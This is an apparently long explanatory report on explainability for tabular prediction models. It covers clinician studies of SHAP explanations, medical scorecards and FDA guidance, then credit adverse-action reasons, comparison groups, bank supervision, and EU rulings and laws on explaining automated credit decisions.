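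### What clinicians do with explanations

Few of these papers test their explanations on the people who would use them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) states that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use its SHAP plots. Existing experiments mostly measure whether explanations make clinicians follow advice, rather than whether clinicians make better decisions.

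*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before operations. Each made decisions before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation in words. Every doctor saw all three versions in varying order, with six cases for each.

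The main measure was the weight of advice, which is the change in a doctor's answer divided by the gap between the first answer and the advice. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The averages were:

| Doctors | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
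| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The most senior doctors gave the least weight to advice without an explanation and changed most when they saw one. Doctors in surgical departments hardly responded to SHAP, averaging 0.48 without it and 0.50 with it. Usability ratings rose from 60 out of 100 to 69 with SHAP and to 73 with the clinical explanation.

These results show that doctors accept advice more readily when a SHAP plot comes with an explanation in clinical language. That doesn't mean they were right to accept it, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice would also raise the weight of advice. The clinical explanation always appeared with SHAP, so it might have worked just as well alone.

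Other experiments found no such effect. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions* (2023), physicians estimated critically ill patients' chances of survival. The software's advice influenced them considerably, but they gave it about the same weight whether or not it came with an explanation.

Explanations taken from a model's own formula can also fail to persuade. When British general practitioners saw estimates from a cancer-risk model called QCancer, their inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. Pálfi and colleagues then added a chart of each feature's contribution, calculated from the model's regression coefficients, but it did not improve the doctors' trust.

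The more important test is whether clinicians follow the model when it is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) asked ten experienced clinicians to compare three explanations of whether a COVID-19 patient needed hospital care: SHAP, a small decision tree fitted around the individual case, and a Bayesian network, which shows how its variables depend on each other. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only 50% were correct, so at least 36% of all predictions were wrong and followed anyway. The sample is tiny, and without a group that saw no explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations caused this.

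Larger studies point to the same risk. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite research in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressants. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not significantly protect hospital clinicians from a deliberately biased model, but these were heatmaps on chest X-rays, not attributions for table columns. Digital Health Insights describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions. Adding written explanations or similar example images to the AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good.

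Clinicians may also judge explanations mainly by plausibility. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who generally liked SHAP. One clinician had expected a certain blood marker to matter most and said of the plot, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A doctor would learn more from an explanation that exposed an odd reason for a prediction than from one that confirmed the doctor's guess.

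The evidence is mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear, clinically relevant explanations can increase trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or reduce it. Greater trust is useful only if the model's predictions are reliable.

### Scorecards at the bedside

Doctors already use many models that need no separate explanation. The Centor score for strep throat gives one point each for fever, swollen and tender neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. Fine and colleagues (2012) checked it on a very large set of visits to US walk-in clinics. Among patients aged 15 and over, 7% of those with no points tested positive for strep, compared with 57% of those with four. A doctor can work out the score without a computer and immediately see what would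 change it.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared the Centor score with several versions of an AI tool. When the AI showed each feature's contribution, clinicians reported trusting its diagnostic advice less than the Centor score's, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI. Reported trust is therefore a poor guide to clinicians' behaviour. The researchers attribute the higher trust in the Centor score partly to familiarity and its endorsement by medical organisations, which may have mattered more than its simple arithmetic.

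Modern algorithms can also produce scorecards. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in hospital patients from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It gives one point each for an earlier seizure and four EEG findings, and two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity. No points means a risk below 5%, two points mean 27%, and six or more mean over 95%. In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested the score on patients from several hospitals and found that an hour of EEG was enough to identify a low-risk group. A hospital can use this to decide who needs longer monitoring. The addition is easy to check, but a trained reader still has to recognise the EEG patterns, and the scorecard does not explain that judgement.

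### Validation and its blind spot

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that good validation might matter more than any explanation. They wrote that current explanation methods cannot reliably show whether an individual prediction is right and may falsely reassure clinicians. They argued that hospitals should instead demand thorough testing on different groups of patients. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite the paper for its warning that unfaithful explanations could mislead regulators as well as users.

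The experiments on clinicians give this argument some support, since doctors sometimes follow wrong predictions that come with explanations. But ordinary validation would not have caught the asthma problem. It compares predictions with outcomes, and asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the prediction of low risk was correct for them. Testing the model on asthmatic patients separately, or at another hospital with the same treatment policy, would not have revealed the problem either. The repaired model would probably have scored slightly worse, because it no longer used a real pattern in the data.

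Reading the model's asthma term revealed the fault before the model influenced any admissions. A trial of its use in admissions could also have revealed the fault, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home. Doctors could recognize the fault because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia patients. If the model had learned an equally harmful pattern about an obscure blood test, experts might have accepted it or even invented a biological reason for it.

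The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly object to using explanations to justify individual decisions, but accept them as a tool for developers and auditors. The pneumonia case is one such audit, of a whole model. A hospital should therefore validate a model and have clinicians inspect its terms or SHAP plots before deployment. It has much weaker grounds for expecting explanations to help a busy doctor recognize which predictions to reject.

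### What the FDA asks for

US regulators look at both validation and explanation. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes when software that advises health professionals is not legally a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria. One is that it lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any criterion is a device, and the agency can regulate it as one.

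The guidance does not require a glass-box model. It recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method in plain language, and report the data and validation results in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether they apply to their own patients. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values. With such a warning, clinicians would have known that a heart rate of 0 in the pneumonia data was not a measurement.

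One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provided summary results. The software still fails the review criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show which key variables influenced the recommendation.

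A SHAP plot, an EBM's terms or a scorecard could supply those key variables. The guidance says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient, but it sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful. It therefore has no specific rule against a developer showing TabNet's masks, which can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the prediction.

The FDA does not regard software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the review criterion, because people rely more on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. National Law Review notes that the agency's January 2026 revision removed most of the language that made urgent uses automatically fail a different criterion. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm is still a device, even if it explains the alarm clearly.

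## Explanations in credit decisions

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons in an adverse action notice. *Part 1002*, the text of Regulation B issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers commercial as well as personal credit.

The Federal Reserve (1999) gave two purposes for these notices. They help some applicants find and fix credit problems, and they may help to detect illegal discrimination. A notice can be accurate without achieving either purpose.

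### What a US notice must contain

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the rule, which the compliance site BankersOnline reproduces, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. For the loan applicant with a late payment and high card use, "your risk score was too high" would break the rule.

Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for denying credit, but ticking the closest one isn't enough if the lender's actual reason was different. In an example quoted on BankersOnline, a lender that counts only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

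The official commentary on Regulation B adds that when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

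These rules exclude some of the methods in earlier sections. Conditional SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model doesn't use, so a lender could report a factor it didn't score. TabNet's masks can assign zero weight to a feature that changes the prediction, so a lender that relied on them could omit a principal reason.

In 2022 the CFPB stated in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and in 2023 it issued another circular about the sample forms. Circulars only interpret existing law, so withdrawing them would leave the requirements of the Act and Regulation B in place.

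### The comparison group

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons but doesn't require any particular method. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, using either the average for all applicants or the average for those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either of these.

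This is the choice of background data under another name. In an additive model, the gap between an applicant's points for a factor and the group's average points is exactly the interventional SHAP value with that group as the background, apart from the sign. (Points on a credit score usually go up as risk goes down.)

The choice can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose the lender accepts applicants up to some maximum probability of default. If the maximum is 30%, the applicants who only just pass are those with a late payment and low card use, at 27%. If it is 50%, they are those with high card use and no late payment, at 38%. The attributions for our applicant are:

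| Comparison group | Loan model without interaction: late payment | Loan model without interaction: card use | Full loan model: late payment | Full loan model: card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.575 | 1.025 |
| Just approved, maximum 30% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Just approved, maximum 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a maximum of 30%, the main reason is the late payment under one accepted method and card use under the other. The same reversal occurs without the interaction, so the interaction isn't responsible. Raising the maximum to 50% makes the late payment the main reason under both methods, although the model and the applicant haven't changed.

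The values are zero, even though a late payment always raises the score, because everyone who just passes at 30% also has a late payment.

Lenders also have to decide what "slightly above" means. If the lender with a 50% maximum counts everyone between 20% and 50% as just approved, the group also includes some people with a late payment and low card use. The late payment then gets an attribution of 1.8 and card use gets 0.25. Their order stays the same here, but the order might change in a model with many similar attributions. A narrow band may contain few people, which makes its averages noisy.

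Another common approach compares applicants with the best possible value of every factor. Compared with someone who has neither problem, card use is the main reason in both versions of the loan model. It scores 1.5 without the interaction and 2 with it, while the other problem scores 1 and 1.5. That contradicts the result for all applicants, so a lender should check that the shortcut agrees with an accepted method before relying on it.

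### Reasons from scorecards, SHAP and attention

A scorecard is the easiest source of reasons. The lender subtracts the group's average points from the applicant's on each factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Anyone with the card and the averages can repeat the calculation. An EBM works the same way except for its pairwise terms, which the lender must report as combinations or divide between the two features.

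The commentary's methods don't apply directly to boosted trees, because no factor has its own points. A lender can use interventional SHAP with one of the two accepted groups as the background and argue that the results are substantially similar to those of the commentary's methods. The argument is reasonable, since SHAP gives the same numbers as the commentary's method when factors don't interact. When they do, the argument depends on accepting SHAP's equal division of each interaction's effect among the factors involved.

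The lender must then translate columns into reasons, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose a refused applicant has these SHAP values:

| Column | SHAP value | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 0.6 | Card use |
| Income | 0.5 | Income |
| Late payments in the past 3 months | 0.4 | Late payments |
| Late payments in the past year | 0.3 | Late payments |
| Largest number of days overdue | 0.2 | Late payments |

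Card use is the main reason if the lender ranks the columns individually, but late payments lead with a total of 0.9 if it first adds up the columns that belong to the same reason. Adding first is usually better because overlapping columns may share one piece of evidence.

A model that has learned an odd relationship can produce odd reasons for refusal. For example, if an unconstrained model has learned that very low card use raises the risk, SHAP may correctly list low card use as a reason. The lender can't replace it with a more sensible reason, because the commentary requires the actual one even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender can fix the problem by changing the model, for example by retraining it so that lower card use never raises the predicted risk.

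Attention weights are the weakest source of reasons because they have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. The notice doesn't have to state this, but the lender needs to know it to avoid reporting one of the applicant's strengths as a reason.

A lender could find the direction of a heavily weighted feature's effect by replacing the feature with its average and checking whether the score falls. But this is a post-hoc query of the model. The size of the fall also measures the feature's effect better than the attention weight does, so the lender would have little reason to use the weight.

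Whichever method it uses, a lender should save the model version, background rows and attributions behind each notice. Hwang and colleagues' German Credit applicant received different main reasons on different runs, so a lender without these records might be unable to reproduce its own explanation if an applicant complained.

### Evidence from lending

The best-known public test of explanations in lending is FICO's 2018 challenge, which used data on home equity credit. Rudin's group entered a two-layer additive model that sorted related features into ten groups, calculated a small score for each group, and combined the scores into a risk of default. A reader could see which group counted most against an applicant and then examine the features in that group. This resembles adding up related columns before ranking them, except that the grouping is part of the model.

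The challenge showed that a readable model could compete on real credit data, but the home equity data made this fairly easy, as Erickson and colleagues later confirmed with their benchmark. The result is therefore weaker evidence about lending to companies.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford, tested explanation tools from seven companies along with open-source tools. Some tools reliably identified features that drove a model's refusals, but the quality varied, and no tool was best for every regulatory purpose. A bank therefore has to test a tool on its own model and can't assume that it works because a well-known company sells it or because it uses Shapley values.

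More recent tests have focused on stability. In the study of 100 credit card default models described earlier, the top feature hardly changed, but a lower-ranked one moved a long way. Variation far down the ranking matters little because notices rarely list more than four reasons, but variation around fourth place determines which reasons the applicant sees.

### Supervision of banks' models

Bank supervisors also examine the models behind these notices. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that a bank should adapt its practices to its size and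 risks.

The new guidance gives applicants weak protection because it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG, the guidance lists interpretability measures among the things a bank can examine when checking whether a model is soundly constructed, but that doesn't require the bank to use a glass-box model.

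The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other AI models remain covered. These clearly include boosted trees, and probably a tabular foundation model when it only predicts a probability of default, although it is a pretrained transformer. Statistically fitted scorecards also remain covered. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, but a fitted scorecard is based on statistical theory even if applying it takes only addition.

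In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a presidential order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for everything usually called artificial intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions and lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying its uses of AI by risk. Under the framework, a bank's legal obligations stay the same even though complex, opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

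The framework creates no new requirements either. But *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically follow such documents closely even though they aren't binding.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect borrowers. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. US lenders already have to give reasons, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee. An applicant who receives plausible reasons can't tell whether the model used them, but an auditor with access to the model could change those features and see whether the decision changes.

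In a speech on November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that developers struggle to make AI models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. The speech was mostly about financial stability and imposed no duties on lenders.

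Bias is hard to detect from individual notices. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. If a model rejects an applicant because of a short employment history, "length of employment" is a faithful reason whether or not it is also a proxy for a protected characteristic. Checking whether it is a proxy requires comparing many applicants from different groups.

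### Colorado's amended law

Colorado's new AI disclosure rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

This complements the federal notice. Suppose the late payment in our applicant's file belongs to someone with the same name. The federal notice might list only card use, as it could for a lender with a 30% maximum, and the applicant would never learn about the mistake. With all the data, the applicant could find it and dispute it. But a model may use hundreds of columns, and a complete list doesn't show which ones mattered, so customers will still need the ranked reasons to know where to look first.

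### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law puts more emphasis on whether a person can challenge a decision. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

CK asked how the firm had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and an Austrian court found that the firm had not provided it. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to disclose, and what should happen if it claimed the information was a trade secret.

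The EU Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, that people are entitled to learn which of their data an organisation used, and how, through a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither disclosing the algorithm nor describing every computational step is sufficient. The explanation has to be clear enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision.

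The ruling doesn't favour glass-box models as such. A lender that sent our applicant the formula −2 + 1·L + 1.5·H + 1·L·H would have disclosed its whole model, yet most people couldn't use the formula to challenge a decision. But the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about a black box wouldn't be enough. A lender with a readable model would still have to write an explanation, although the model would make it easier to write an accurate one.

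The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A lender with a 50% maximum could tell our applicant that it used their payment record and card use, and that it would have approved the same application without the late payment. SHAP values alone don't show this, so the lender has to run the model again with the changed value, which takes one query for any type of model.

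Counterfactuals are harder to give when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. Dun & Bradstreet could work out how CK's score would change, but only someone who knew the operator's minimum score could say whether the operator would have accepted her. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that its client made the final decision, but it may need information from that client to give a useful answer.

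Trade secrets don't remove the duty to explain either. If a company believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A vendor of black-box scores can therefore withhold some details from applicants only if the authority or court allows it.

### Consumer credit and Article 86

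The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review. SmarterArticles cites the legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who contrasts this with the GDPR, where the right depends on a decision based "solely" on automated processing. Under the directive, a lender can't escape the duty to explain simply by having an employee approve the score.

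Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

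Article 86 may add little for an ordinary loan refusal, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also requires less detail about the person's data than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does. A lender might satisfy Article 86 by listing the main features and describing how it used the score.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on those rules for the definition of a high-risk system, so postponing the definition could leave it unclear whether anyone can use the right in the meantime. Borrowers' rights under the GDPR and the directive don't depend on the Act's timetable.

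### Whether the refusal was wrong

Several papers from 2026 question whether current methods can give people what the Court promised. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research that tries to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

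The loan example supports a limited version of this criticism. SHAP assigns 1.575 to our applicant's late payment whether the record is correct or belongs to someone else. The applicant can discover the error only because they know their own history and can see from the explanation what to check. This benefit comes from naming the feature, not from the size of the attribution.

A faulty model is much harder to detect. Suppose late payments barely predict future defaults, but the model overestimated their effect because it was trained on data from an unusual year. SHAP would still report 1.575, because it describes the model. The applicant would need data on other borrowers to show that the effect was too large. A scorecard wouldn't help, since it would display the same mistaken points.

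Even the lender may not have the necessary data. It sees whether approved applicants repay, but it usually doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have. This resembles the pneumonia problem, where the hospital's own treatment decisions shaped the outcomes in its records. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its standard and tracking their payments, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

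Attributions can help an applicant dispute the facts used in a credit decision, but challenging the model itself is mainly a job for auditors and regulators. If a right depends on each applicant bringing a challenge, those challenges will uncover incorrect records more often than flawed models.

### Reasons and advice

Applicants often want to know what to change before they apply again, and the main reason for a refusal may be bad advice. The outcomes for our applicant would be:

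| Change | Default probability | Maximum 30% | Maximum 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Refused | Refused |
| No late payment | 38% | Refused | Approved |
| Low card use | 27% | Approved | Approved |

When the comparison group is all applicants, the late payment is the main reason for refusal. If the maximum is 30%, an applicant who waits until the late payment is no longer recent will be refused again, at 38%, whereas reducing card use would have led to approval. The comparison with people who had only just passed is more useful here because it ranks card use first.

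But that comparison isn't reliable advice either. With a maximum of 50%, it gives card use an attribution of zero, although reducing card use alone would be enough for approval. Reducing card use may also be faster, since the applicant can pay down a card within weeks but can't undo a late payment.

A counterfactual tells a rejected applicant directly what change would have led to approval, such as a lower card balance, but it holds only under certain conditions. The applicant might pay down the card with a new loan, which would change other inputs to the model. The lender might also retrain the model or change its approval cutoff before the next application. And a model can respond to a change that doesn't make the person more likely to repay, such as moving a balance from one card to another just before applying.

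The lender should therefore present advice separately from the reasons in the notice. It can limit the search to changes the applicant could realistically make, run the complete altered application through the model, and tell the applicant that approval isn't guaranteed. If several changes would work, it can offer more than one. The notice must still list the late payment if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't change it.
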